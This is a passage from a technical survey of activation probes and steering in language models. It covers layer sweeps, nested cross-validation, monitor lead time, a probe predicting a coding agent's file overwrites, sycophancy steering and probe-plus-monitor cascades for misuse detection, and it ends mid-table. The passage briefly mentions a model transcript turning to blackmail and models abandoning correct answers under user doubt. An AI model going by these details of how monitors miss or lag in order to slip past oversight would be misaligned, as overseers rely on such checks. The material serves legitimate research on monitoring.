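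Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images. The best layers for recognising an emotion were 27, 25 and 10 respectively, and the best for inducing one were 20, 15 and 19. The paper's headline 26-fold difference in effect for the first model, Qwen2.5-Omni, compares steering at four layers with steering at layer 27 alone. Steering at a single layer raised joy by 0.15 at layer 18 and by 0.02 at layer 27, a 7-fold difference, and the 95 per cent interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

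Wang and colleagues decided beforehand that peaks at least five layers apart would count as a dissociation. This is a weak test, because if both peaks fell at random, a 28-layer model would pass 70 per cent of the time, and all three models would pass together about 40 per cent of the time. Even a curve of pure noise has a peak, and in the third model, steering towards joy at four layers had no clear effect. Their full sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni is better evidence. Across 16,800 generated texts, steering had almost no effect at either end of the network and the largest effect in the middle.

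Steering at one layer can also take effect there but fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered along a probe's weights at the layer where probes were near their most accurate. The effect faded within a few layers, and it reached the output only when the steering was applied across a range of layers. Similar fading is one possible reason why editing autoencoder features at a single layer changed no answers in the triage study.

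Reading and writing therefore need separate sweeps over layers and token positions. The reading sweep is scored by how well the probe predicts, and the writing sweep by how much behaviour changes at equal side effects. A gate, which uses a probe's reading to control whether activations are changed, is also limited by the order in which layers run. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a program cannot read layer 27 and then change layer 20 for the same token, because layer 20 has already run. It has to read earlier, process the token twice, or apply the result to the next token.

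### A layer that works in one direction may fail in the other

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran a much larger sweep, with about 1.32 million generated texts from seven models. The behaviour was easy to score: the language in which the model answers. For each layer, Srivastav took the main axis of variation that best separated sentences in two languages and pushed the residual stream along it. In the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B, steering worked best at these layers:

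| Change of language | Effective layers |
|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17–23 |
| Chinese to English | A much broader range |
| English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Spanish to English | 12–17 |

The pattern also varied by model. Llama-3.2-1B responded to English-to-Spanish steering across its early and middle layers. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5 per cent of the texts in the sweep switched from Chinese to English without becoming repetitive, but only 6.6 per cent switched from English to Chinese. A layer chosen for one model, language pair or direction is therefore a poor guide to the right layer for another.

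At layer 18 of the 2B model, pushing along the axis made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random push of equal length. In some larger Qwen models, however, random pushes also moved the output noticeably towards English. Steering towards English may therefore be easy partly because models default to English when disturbed.

A sweep scored only by the target behaviour can select a layer where steering damages the model's output. In all 20 of Srivastav's full sweeps, strong steering in late layers damaged the text, typically from about three quarters of the way through the network. On a set of school science questions, strong steering produced Chinese in every response, but no response gave a valid final answer. Moderate steering produced Chinese reasoning in 98 per cent of responses, but accuracy fell from 92 to 80.5 per cent. Instructing the model to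 use Chinese worked in 70.5 per cent of responses, with 85.5 per cent accuracy.

### Attention or MLP?

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared sites on models that give a correct answer and abandon it when the user expresses doubt. In Gemma 3 4B, probes detected this with 99.6 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3 per cent in the MLP output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers abandoned:

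| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the attention heads did best on both models, although the other probes were nearly perfect classifiers. If the test had 164 questions, which is consistent with the rates, the number of abandoned answers fell from 44 to 21 on Llama, a large effect, but only from 35 to 31 on Gemma. The experiment also varied more than the site. Genadi and colleagues could tune how many heads to steer as well as how strongly, and those heads could lie in several layers, whereas their residual-stream tests steered individual layers.

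Strength can decide which site appears to win. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, used steering without a probe. They pushed 20 parallel answers away from one another, so that a model asked to write software tests would write more varied ones. Averaged over five sampling temperatures, the results for Gemma 1.1 2B were:

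| Site and strength | Tests that run (%) | Lines of code covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 0.1 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Attention, 0.5 | 4.0 | 36.2 |
| MLP, 0.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| MLP, 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The MLP looks like the better site at strength 0.1, and attention looks better at 0.5. When each site is steered at its better strength, steering attention gives slightly higher code coverage and steering the MLP produces more tests that run. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention tolerates stronger steering. But they scale the strength to the size of the activations at each site, so 0.5 may be a much larger disturbance at the MLP. A fair comparison would sweep strengths separately at each site, then compare the sites at equal side effects.

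### Steered states that persist in a conversation

To save computation, a program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *key-value cache* and reuses them for later tokens. If the program steers the model's first reply, the cache keeps keys and values computed from the steered activations. New tokens steered in the next turn also attend to these cached values, so the total effect can grow even though the strength α stays the same. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids this build-up by editing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. The choice of token matters here too, since *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found that the system prompt, the markers that separate turns and the last prompt token influence later computation far more than other positions.

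*Improving Activation Steering*, a project page for a method called GCAD, describes the build-up as cache contamination. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct various personas and tracked its conversations over many turns. Coherence drifted by an average of −18.6 with standard steering of the residual stream and −1.9 with GCAD. At the tenth turn, expression of the intended trait was 78.0 per cent with standard steering and 93.1 per cent with GCAD. A model that received its persona from a prompt stayed coherent in the same test, so the length of the conversation alone cannot explain the drift.

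GCAD adds its steering vector to the attention output, but it also differs from standard steering in deriving the direction from what a system prompt contributes to attention, making smaller changes and using a gate at each token. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from steering at the attention output. It also does not show whether coherence is lost because of the cached activations or the text, since an odd reply stays in the conversation and can make the next one less coherent. Testing this requires more than one turn. An experimenter could discard the cache after each turn and recompute it from the same text without steering. If coherence recovered, the cache was the cause.

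### Why the best of 32 layers looks better than it is

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at every one of a model's 32 layers. With 100 positive and 100 negative test cases, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors are independent, the largest of 32 estimates lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the truth:

expected best score = 0.80 + 2.07 × 0.03 ≈ 0.86

Suppose a text monitor has a true AUROC of 0.83 and the experimenter tests one version of it. The probe will appear about 3 points better than the monitor when it is 3 points worse.

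In practice the layers' errors are correlated, because every layer is scored on the same cases. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the bias falls from 0.06 to 0.03, which is still enough to hide the text monitor's lead.

*Nested cross-validation* removes this bias by keeping the cases that choose the layer apart from the cases that score it:

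1. Divide the cases into five parts, keeping related cases together, such as several answers to one question.
2. Set one part aside. Within the other four, use ordinary cross-validation to score every layer, and choose the best.
3. Fit a probe at that layer on all four parts, and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts, and average the five scores from step 3.

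With 32 equally good layers, the results might look like this:

| Part set aside | Layer chosen | Score during selection | Score on the part set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The scores in the last column vary widely because each part has only 40 cases, but luck during selection cannot raise them. Their average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search over layers, so the chosen layer can differ from row to row. To build the final probe, the experimenter repeats the search on all the data.

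Steering also needs separate cases for choosing a layer and testing it, but repeating a sweep five times can take too much compute when every score requires generating text. A single split into tuning and test cases takes less. Mendi and Bent chose the layer for their probes using only training data. Sadeghi and Becker first chose and scored each layer's best probing direction on the same held-out cases. When they instead chose it on one part of those cases and scored it on the other, the comparison between layers barely changed. Their steering results were less stable. At two late layers of Gemma, the direction that worked best on the first part of the held-out data moved truthfulness the wrong way on the second.

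Results from small tuning sets call for extra caution. Zhu and colleagues ranked 18 layers of Gemma on a tenth of their tasks, and layer 11 tied for fifth place while layers 10 and 12 came last. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so jumps like this suggest noise. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a related risk. The researchers chose layers where the behaviour they were studying appeared more often or more clearly, so the frequency they measured there is probably an overestimate.

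Each baseline must also be tuned over as many settings as the probe. Nested cross-validation stops luck from inflating the scores, but a method tuned over more settings is still more likely to find a better one. If a steering method is tried at 32 layers with 10 strengths each, prompting should be tried with 320 wordings, or both searches should be cut to the same smaller size. The random direction should also be tuned to its own best layer and strength, because random pushes may have little effect at the layer that works best for the probe's direction.

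## At which step of generation does a reading or an intervention help?

A probe that reads activations early in an answer leaves time to act, but the model may not yet have settled on what it will do. Later readings are usually more accurate, but by then less of the answer can still change. Every term in the break-even formula except the failure rate p therefore depends on the step t:

gain(t) = p·TPR(t)·r(t) − (1 − p)·FPR(t)·d(t)

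Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs would fail, and the threshold at each step flags 5 per cent of the good runs:

| Step | TPR | Rescue rate r | Break rate d | Rescued | Broken | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 20 | 10 | +1.0 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 36 | 8 | +2.8 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9 | 2 | +0.7 |

The late probe is the most accurate classifier here but works worst as a trigger for intervention, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing the step.

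### Measuring lead time

*Lead time* is the number of tokens between a monitor's first alarm and the event it should warn of:

lead time = position of the event − position of the first alarm

It is negative if the alarm comes too late. To find out how far ahead a probe can predict an event, an experimenter can score it on activations from a fixed number of tokens k before the event:

1. In each run where the event occurs, find the token e at which it begins.
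2. Take the activation at token e − k, which cannot contain anything the model wrote later.
3. For each of these runs, take an activation from a similar position in a run without the event.
4. Fit a probe to these activations, score it on held-out runs, and repeat for other values of k. Use the same runs each time, since short runs would otherwise drop out as k grows.

This score assumes that the token to check is already known. A live monitor checks every token, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one token in a thousand, and these errors are independent, it will raise an alarm in 39 per cent of clean 500-token runs. The experimenter should therefore set the threshold by the share of clean runs that raise any alarm, rather than the share of clean tokens flagged.

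De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set thresholds this way for probes that predict repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches a limit of 4,096 tokens. They trained linear probes to fire from 256 tokens before the loop began, and allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of healthy responses. Each cell below gives the percentage of first alarms that came before the loop, then the median lead time in tokens. Both figures cover only the looping responses in which an alarm fired, about a third of them for random alarms.

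| Monitor | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 66 / 172 | 59 / 137 | 26 / −108 |
| Share of recent tokens that repeat earlier ones | 30 / −148 | 36 / −231 | 20 / −192 |
| Fires only at the token limit | 0 / −3,276 | 0 / −2,958 | 0 / −3,688 |
| Random alarms | 25 / −985 | 34 / −632 | 17 / −1,254 |

The rule that fires only at the token limit can never give a warning, yet its AUROC for whole responses is above 0.998 on all three models. AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing between probes. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC on validation data, and the rank correlation with how much of the 256-token warning window each probe flagged on new data was only 0.33. When they ranked the probes by how much of that window each flagged on validation data, the correlation was 0.94.

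The probes clearly raise alarms earlier than the text rule on Apertus and Llama. However, the share of early first alarms fell to 20 per cent for Llama and 12 per cent for Mistral on prompts from two sources left out of training.

The useful lead time depends on what the program does after the alarm. If it only needs to stop the model, a late alarm is nearly as good as an early one. A typical loop on Mistral wastes about 3,700 tokens, so stopping 108 tokens into it avoids about 97 per cent of the waste, while the text rule would avoid about 95 per cent. A warning before the loop matters more if the program can steer or resample to prevent it, but De Negri and colleagues tested no intervention.

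### Predicting a file overwrite before the command exists

*Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati's report from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested a probe on a coding agent that worked on real software bugs by running shell commands. After each command, a program compared the files with a snapshot taken at the start and counted an overwrite if an original file had changed or disappeared. The probe read layer 35 at the marker that opens a tool call, when the model has committed to calling a tool but has not written any of the command.

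In an early version of the experiment, the agent also had a dedicated editing tool, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.981. But knowing which tool the agent was about to call was alone enough to reach 0.959. Sarfati therefore removed the editing tool and matched each overwrite with a harmless command of the same kind, for example one Python script with another. On 350 matched calls from new repositories, the probe's AUROC was 0.986.

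The model had written some reasoning just before 156 of these calls. Sarfati compared the probe with two monitors that read this reasoning:

| Monitor | AUROC | Overwrites caught at the same false-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.994 | 96.9 |
| Language-model judge | 0.893 | 9.4 |
| Word counts | 0.893 | 14.1 |

The 1.1 per cent false-alarm rate in the last column comes from one of the 92 harmless calls, so the exact percentages are uncertain. On the 194 calls with no written reasoning, the probe still scored 0.978.

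The differences are large, but the judge saw only a short description of the setting and the reasoning for the current call, while the activations also depend on everything earlier in the transcript. In one of Sarfati's examples, the agent announced that it would apply a fix, ran a command to inspect the code, and then tried to edit the file without writing any further reasoning. A monitor that had read the announcement could have expected the edit. The experiment therefore shows that the probe beats a judge given the agent's latest reasoning, but a judge given the whole transcript would be a fairer baseline.

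Sarfati trained another probe on the token just before the marker and applied it, without retraining, further back in the reasoning. Its AUROC fell from 0.962 one token earlier to 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens earlier. These figures come from at most 40 calls. Fitting a new probe at each distance, as in the procedure above, might show a slower decline.

Blocking an overwrite doesn't require this lead time, because the program that runs the agent's commands can hold each one until a monitor has read it. A classifier using the text of the command had an AUROC of 0.966, and a write-protected copy of the files would stop every overwrite. Sarfati recommends combining the probe with an exact safeguard of this kind. Lead time would help more if the program steered the model away from writing the command, but Sarfati did not try to intervene.

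The agent also never disobeyed an instruction to leave files alone in the 2,110 commands where it had one. Every overwrite the probe correctly flagged was therefore permitted. On a sample of 600 harmless commands from the episodes that forbade changes, the probe raised 10 false alarms.

### A late reading may only preview the next words

Just before a model writes its answer, its activations have to contain what it needs to write the next word, so a probe can identify the answer there even if its success is weak evidence of when the model settled on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) measured probe accuracy at different distances from the answer, using reasoning puzzles with several candidate answers. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the final answer 18 per cent of the time, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion.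 Accuracy rose to 39 per cent at four tokens before and 86 per cent at one.

They then tested probes on the token just before the model named a *wrong* candidate while reasoning towards the right answer. A probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent by guessing. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent by guessing. At these positions, the probes could read from the activations what the model was about to write, but almost nothing about its final answer.

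This is not true of every model and task. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. The experiments differed in model, task, token positions and type of probe, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Any study of early answers can easily fit both targets at the same positions as a check.

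Sarfati's probe passes a version of this check. The words immediately after the marker are the same in every call, so the probe cannot have succeeded just by predicting the next token.

### Finding the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable

The point at which a solution goes wrong may be less obvious in the text than a file overwrite. Subhnil and colleagues located it by sampling. They took solutions that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B wrote to hard mathematics problems and split them into steps of at least 400 tokens. They sampled 8 continuations, or 16 in some cases, from the prefix at about every second step. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the prefix's value, V(t).

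A prefix with a low value can still lead to a better one if the model corrects itself. Subhnil and colleagues therefore use the best value at this step or any later one:

V*(t) = the maximum of V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

A solution loses recovery at the first step where V*(t) is at most 0.1. With 8 rollouts per prefix, this means that no rollout succeeds from that step or any later one. A failed solution might look like this:

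| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts (of 8) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| V(t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| V*(t) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

At step 8, the model loses its ability to recover the solution. No rollout succeeded at step 4, but the solution was recoverable again at step 6, so step 4 does not count as the point of loss.

V* also gives exact definitions of the three kinds of failure introduced earlier. If V* is at most 0.1 before the model has written anything, the problem is beyond the model. If V* starts above 0.1 and later falls to 0.1 or below, one step ruined the solution. If V* never falls that low, the solution is a near miss. For the 4B model, about 56 per cent of failures were on problems beyond it, 39 per cent were ruined by one step and 5 per cent were near misses. For the 8B model, the shares were about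 53, 38 and 9 per cent.

Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided to count a probe as using information from the activations only if its AUROC beat the best baseline without activations by 0.05, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. Their probe for correct final answers scored 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05.

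A lead below the margin can still be useful, since adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. Another classifier read sparse features computed from the activations of a finished wrong solution and distinguished problems beyond the model's ability from those where one step ruined the solution. It beat its best baseline by 0.055 on the 8B model, which meets the margin, and by 0.049 on the 4B model, which narrowly misses it.

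Locating the ruinous step, where recovery was lost, was harder. The baseline was a *length rule*, which places this step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. The rule works because ruinous steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 per cent of the way through for the 4B model and 75 per cent for the 8B. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the actual one.

| Model | Probe trained to predict | Located by probe (%) | Located by length rule (%) | Runs in which the probe won |
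|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | The step itself | 46.3 | 46.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Success rates of the rollouts | 42.9 | 50.3 | 0 of 5 |

On the 4B model, the length rule did nearly as well as the probes. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 points under one weighting of the training data, but the advantage under the other weighting was not statistically clear. For about a third of the solutions, only one of the two methods found the step, and it was the probes about as often as the length rule. A predictor that combined length with activations might therefore do better than either.

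Both methods in the 4B comparison need the finished solution, so they could not trigger an intervention while the model is writing. They could still help choose where to restart a failed solution.

A more basic problem is that a probe that reads only the prefix can't distinguish runs that diverge later. Suppose a second run shares the first four steps of the solution in the table, but all its later rollouts fail. The second run lost recovery at step 4, and the first at step 8. Their activations at step 4 are identical, as were those in Fomin and colleagues' two transcripts before one turned to blackmail. No probe can label both runs correctly at that step, although it can estimate the chance that recovery is lost.

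Subhnil and colleagues prove the general result that a probe can identify V*(t) exactly only if the prefix already determines it. They did not measure how often the prefix determines it. The proof also cannot explain why the 4B probe failed, since that probe read the whole solution.

Noisy labels are a more likely reason. The researchers labelled some solutions twice, with different numbers of rollouts. Of 815 solutions classed as ruined by a single step in one labelling, 84 fell into a different category in the other. An indexing error also made the program read activations too early, so for about half of the solutions, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The activations may therefore encode which step ruined the solution, even though these probes did not find it.

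### Separating a warning from the passage of time

Steps that ruin a solution come late, so a score that simply falls as a failing solution goes on will be low at those steps and could appear to detect them. The correctness probe's score was lower at the step that ruined the solution than at the solution's other steps, by 0.021 for the 4B model and 0.035 for the 8B model.

Subhnil and colleagues checked this by comparing the ruinous step t₀ only with *position-matched* steps. In a solution with L steps, these are the other steps t for which

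|t − t₀| / (L − 1) ≤ 0.15

If a solution has 21 steps, numbered from 0, and step 14 ruins it, the comparison uses only steps 11 to 13 and 15 to 17. This restriction shrank the drop to 0.002 for the 4B model, with an interval that included zero, and to 0.005 for the 8B model. Position therefore accounts for about 91 per cent of the apparent signal in one model and 85 per cent in the other.

Matching steps within a solution does not control for differences in length between runs. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a monitor can perform well just by flagging long responses. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses as these grew longer. A fair comparison would use only healthy responses that are still running at the same token position.

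The comparison should also include a rule that flags any response still running at a fixed token count, set so that only 5 per cent of healthy responses run that long. Unlike the rule that waits for the token limit, this one could flag a possible loop early. None of the six baselines works this way. For probes that trigger interventions, the fixed-schedule trigger has the same role.

Position explains much less of the overwrite result. Sarfati matched calls by step in the episode and prompt length. A classifier given only those two numbers and whether the model had written any reasoning had an AUROC of 0.576.

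### Steering at a single step

To find out when an intervention works, an experimenter can steer at one token and vary which token it is. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, did this with sparse autoencoder features that are more active when a model reasons step by step. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer school mathematics problems directly, without explanation, then strengthened one feature while the model computed its first token:

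| Condition | Correct (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.5 | 17 |
| Direct answer, random feature strengthened | 26.1 | 29 |
| Direct answer, reasoning feature strengthened | 73.3 | 83 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 79.3 | 234 |

He and colleagues found that the intervention worked less well when they applied it at later tokens. With a single feature, the effect dropped sharply after the first token and soon almost vanished, but with ten features it faded more gradually.

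Part of this decline may occur because direct answers are so short. Some end after about three tokens, so a later intervention comes after the model has given its answer or finished writing. Comparing only the responses still in progress at each step would exclude the finished ones, but not those that already contain the answer. A better test of timing would use a task on which the unsteered model writes at length.

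The random features show that an arbitrary push at the start does not produce the gain. But the researchers report no random pushes at later steps, so the experiment does not show how the model's sensitivity to disturbances in general changes during generation.

A simple text baseline is also missing. In one example, steering changed the most likely first token from part of a direct answer to "Let", a common way to begin an explanation. The baseline would insert "Let" at the start of the answer without steering. If this raised accuracy as much as steering did, the first step would matter mainly because it determines how the answer begins.

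*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a similar advantage for early intervention in a different kind of model, one that starts with blanks and fills in a block of text over several passes. When the researchers limited steering to selected passes, the first accounted for most of its effect on refusals. This intervention is early in the computation rather than in the text, so short answers cannot explain the result in the same way.

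### Different continuations from the same prefix

A direct way to test an intervention partway through an answer is to continue the same prefix with and without it. Sampling several continuations shows how often the outcome changes by chance.

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used this design on logic puzzles. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a diagram with arrows and no loops. Here, the arrows show which statements in a proof support which conclusions. The researchers trained probes to recover this graph from Qwen3-4B's activations. After 384 tokens of an answer, they adjusted the activations where the model had mentioned statements from the proof, to move the probes' output closer to the correct graph. They then recomputed the rest of the prefix from the adjusted activations and let the model continue.

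They took 121 puzzles that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, and sampled three continuations of each:

| Steering after | Correct, originally wrong (of 363) | Correct, originally right (of 363) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

Resampling alone rescued 47 continuations, so the first push added 16, or 4.4 percentage points. If the continuations were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.7 points, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive. The gain with all three pushes is 7.2 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

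Zhong and colleagues do not report testing a random push of equal size at the same steps. The puzzles have true-or-false answers, so a push that merely made the model guess would raise accuracy on the puzzles it had got wrong and lower accuracy on those it had got right. Accuracy on the latter did not fall, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. But only a test with a random push could show how much the direction of the push mattered.

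The experiment also does not show which step is best. The later pushes added eight correct continuations and then two, but they were never tested without the first push. The smaller gains could mean that later pushes are weaker or that the first had already fixed the easiest cases. Testing each push on its own would distinguish these explanations. The method cannot yet improve answers in practice, because the researchers needed the correct proof to calculate each push.

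*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why such tests should include a push in a random direction. In its experiment with the model OLMo, a random push lowered the measured rate of a category labelled "social" by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at double that strength. Pushing along the probe's direction raised the rate by 24 and 34 points relative to the random push. A comparison with only the unpushed model would have underestimated the direction's effect by about 7 points.

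A full timing experiment would save prefixes at several points in each answer. From each one, it would sample continuations with no push, a random push and the probe's push, all at the same strength:

effect of the direction at step t = success with the probe's push at t − success with a random push at t

If both pushes lose their effect at the same rate, the model has become harder to disturb in general. If only the probe's push loses its effect, the probe's direction matters less at later steps.

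## Is a probe worth running when it is no more accurate than a text monitor?

A monitor must read every step of every run to catch the right moment for an intervention, and nearly all of those steps may be harmless. Its running cost therefore matters as well as its accuracy. A probe that is no more accurate than a text monitor, or even somewhat less accurate, can still improve results if the money it saves is spent on better checks elsewhere.

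### Why a probe costs so little

A linear probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and needs one multiplication and one addition for each number in them. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so the probe needs about 16,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or about a million times as many as the probe.

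A text monitor may also read the same token many times. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds up its cost as

cost = price per token read × tokens read + price per token written × tokens written

If an agent exchanges 50 messages of 400 tokens each, a text monitor that checks each message alone processes 20,000 tokens, while one that reprocesses the whole history after every message processes 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 510,000. Reusing stored computation reduces the computation needed. A probe doesn't need to reprocess the history because each activation already depends on the preceding text.

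Running a probe still takes some time and memory. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that copying out one layer's activations slowed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.067 per cent when it handled eight requests at once. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured a complete system at Reflection AI, in which a small recurrent network scores every token that the model Beam reads or writes. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the model's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8 per cent. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe ran on a fifth GPU of its own, output fell by 0.6 per cent.

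One could also get activations by running the finished transcript through the model a second time. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much accuracy this loses. Their monitors predicted whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some used activations from the original run, and others used a rerun with a paraphrased prompt, a different chat format or an added system prompt. The original run's advantage over the best alternative was at most 0.014 AUROC. These monitors were adapters that read the whole run, not linear probes, but the result suggests that using the original activations mainly saves the compute of a second run.

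### A cheap screen and an expensive check

In a two-stage system (a *cascade*), the probe scores every conversation and a language model checks only those the probe flags. Let π be the share of conversations that are harmful. The probe flags a share R₁ of the harmful ones and F₁ of the harmless ones, and costs c₁ per conversation. The language model costs c₂ per conversation it checks, and flags a share R₂ of the harmful conversations that reach it. Then

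share passed on = π·R₁ + (1 − π)·F₁

cost per conversation = c₁ + (share passed on)·c₂

recall = R₁·R₂

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. A text monitor costs 1 cent per conversation, catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The probe costs a thousandth of a cent per conversation and, at a low threshold, flags 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The last row of the table uses a monitor that costs 10 cents per conversation and catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones, with the same false-alarm rate as the first monitor. The two stages, probe and monitor, make their errors independently.

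| System | Cost ($) | Harmful caught (of 1,000) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks everything | 10,000 | 800 | 999 |
| Monitor checks a random 5.2% | 519 | 42 | 52 |
| Probe, then monitor | 519 | 760 | 50 |
| Probe, then the better monitor | 5,100 | 903 | 50 |

On its own, this probe would raise about 50,000 false alarms for 950 true ones, far too many for it to be useful as an alarm. As a screen for the text monitor, it cuts the cost by 95 per cent but loses 40 of the monitor's 800 catches. The setup in the last row catches more than the original monitor did, at about half the cost.

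The loss from screening depends on how much the probe's errors overlap with the monitor's. If the monitor would also have missed the 50 harmful conversations that the probe misses, screening loses no detections. If the monitor would have caught all 50, the combined system catches 750. The combined system's recall cannot exceed the probe's recall, R₁, even if the monitor is perfect.

The probe should be compared here with another cheap screen. *StepShield* (2026) used fixed text patterns to classify 74.2 per cent of an agent's steps and called a language-model judge only for the rest. If such rules worked as well in the example, they would cut the cost to about $2,600 without a probe. Compared with that, the probe would save about $2,100 rather than $9,500.

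Whether a probe or a small trained text classifier is the better choice may depend on the number of labels. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested both on requests reworded so that their surface suggests the wrong answer. With 500 examples per class, a classifier using text embeddings (vectors that summarise a passage) had an AUROC of 0.80, and the best activation monitor had 0.77. With 2,000 per class, a probe was 0.11 ahead on prompts with an added framing and led in all 15 models.

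### High-stakes conversations and dangerous prompts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using synthetic conversations, and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. They compared the probes with baseline Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some prompted and others fine-tuned on the same synthetic data.

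The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, higher than that of the 1-billion-parameter models and Gemma-3-12B but lower than that of the prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that the probes used about a millionth of the language models' compute, excluding the compute needed to produce the activations. With enough added labelled examples from the test datasets' sources, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but the fine-tuned baselines did not get the same examples.

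Their cascade sent the conversations with probe scores nearest the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. It often matched a language model's accuracy with a half or a third of the compute, but it never beat the best one, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing cases near the median suits the test data because half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two classes. In traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the median conversation is plainly harmless, so the rule would send the wrong cases to the language model. A threshold like the one in the worked example avoids this.

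Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, compared probes with classifiers built for the same job. Probes and classifiers alike learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The best cheap probe scores each token, keeps a running average and reports its highest value:

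average(t) = 0.5 × score(t) + 0.5 × average(t − 1)

The study measured accuracy at false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Compute figures are percentages of the compute that the guarded model uses. The figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model.

| Detector | Cost (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
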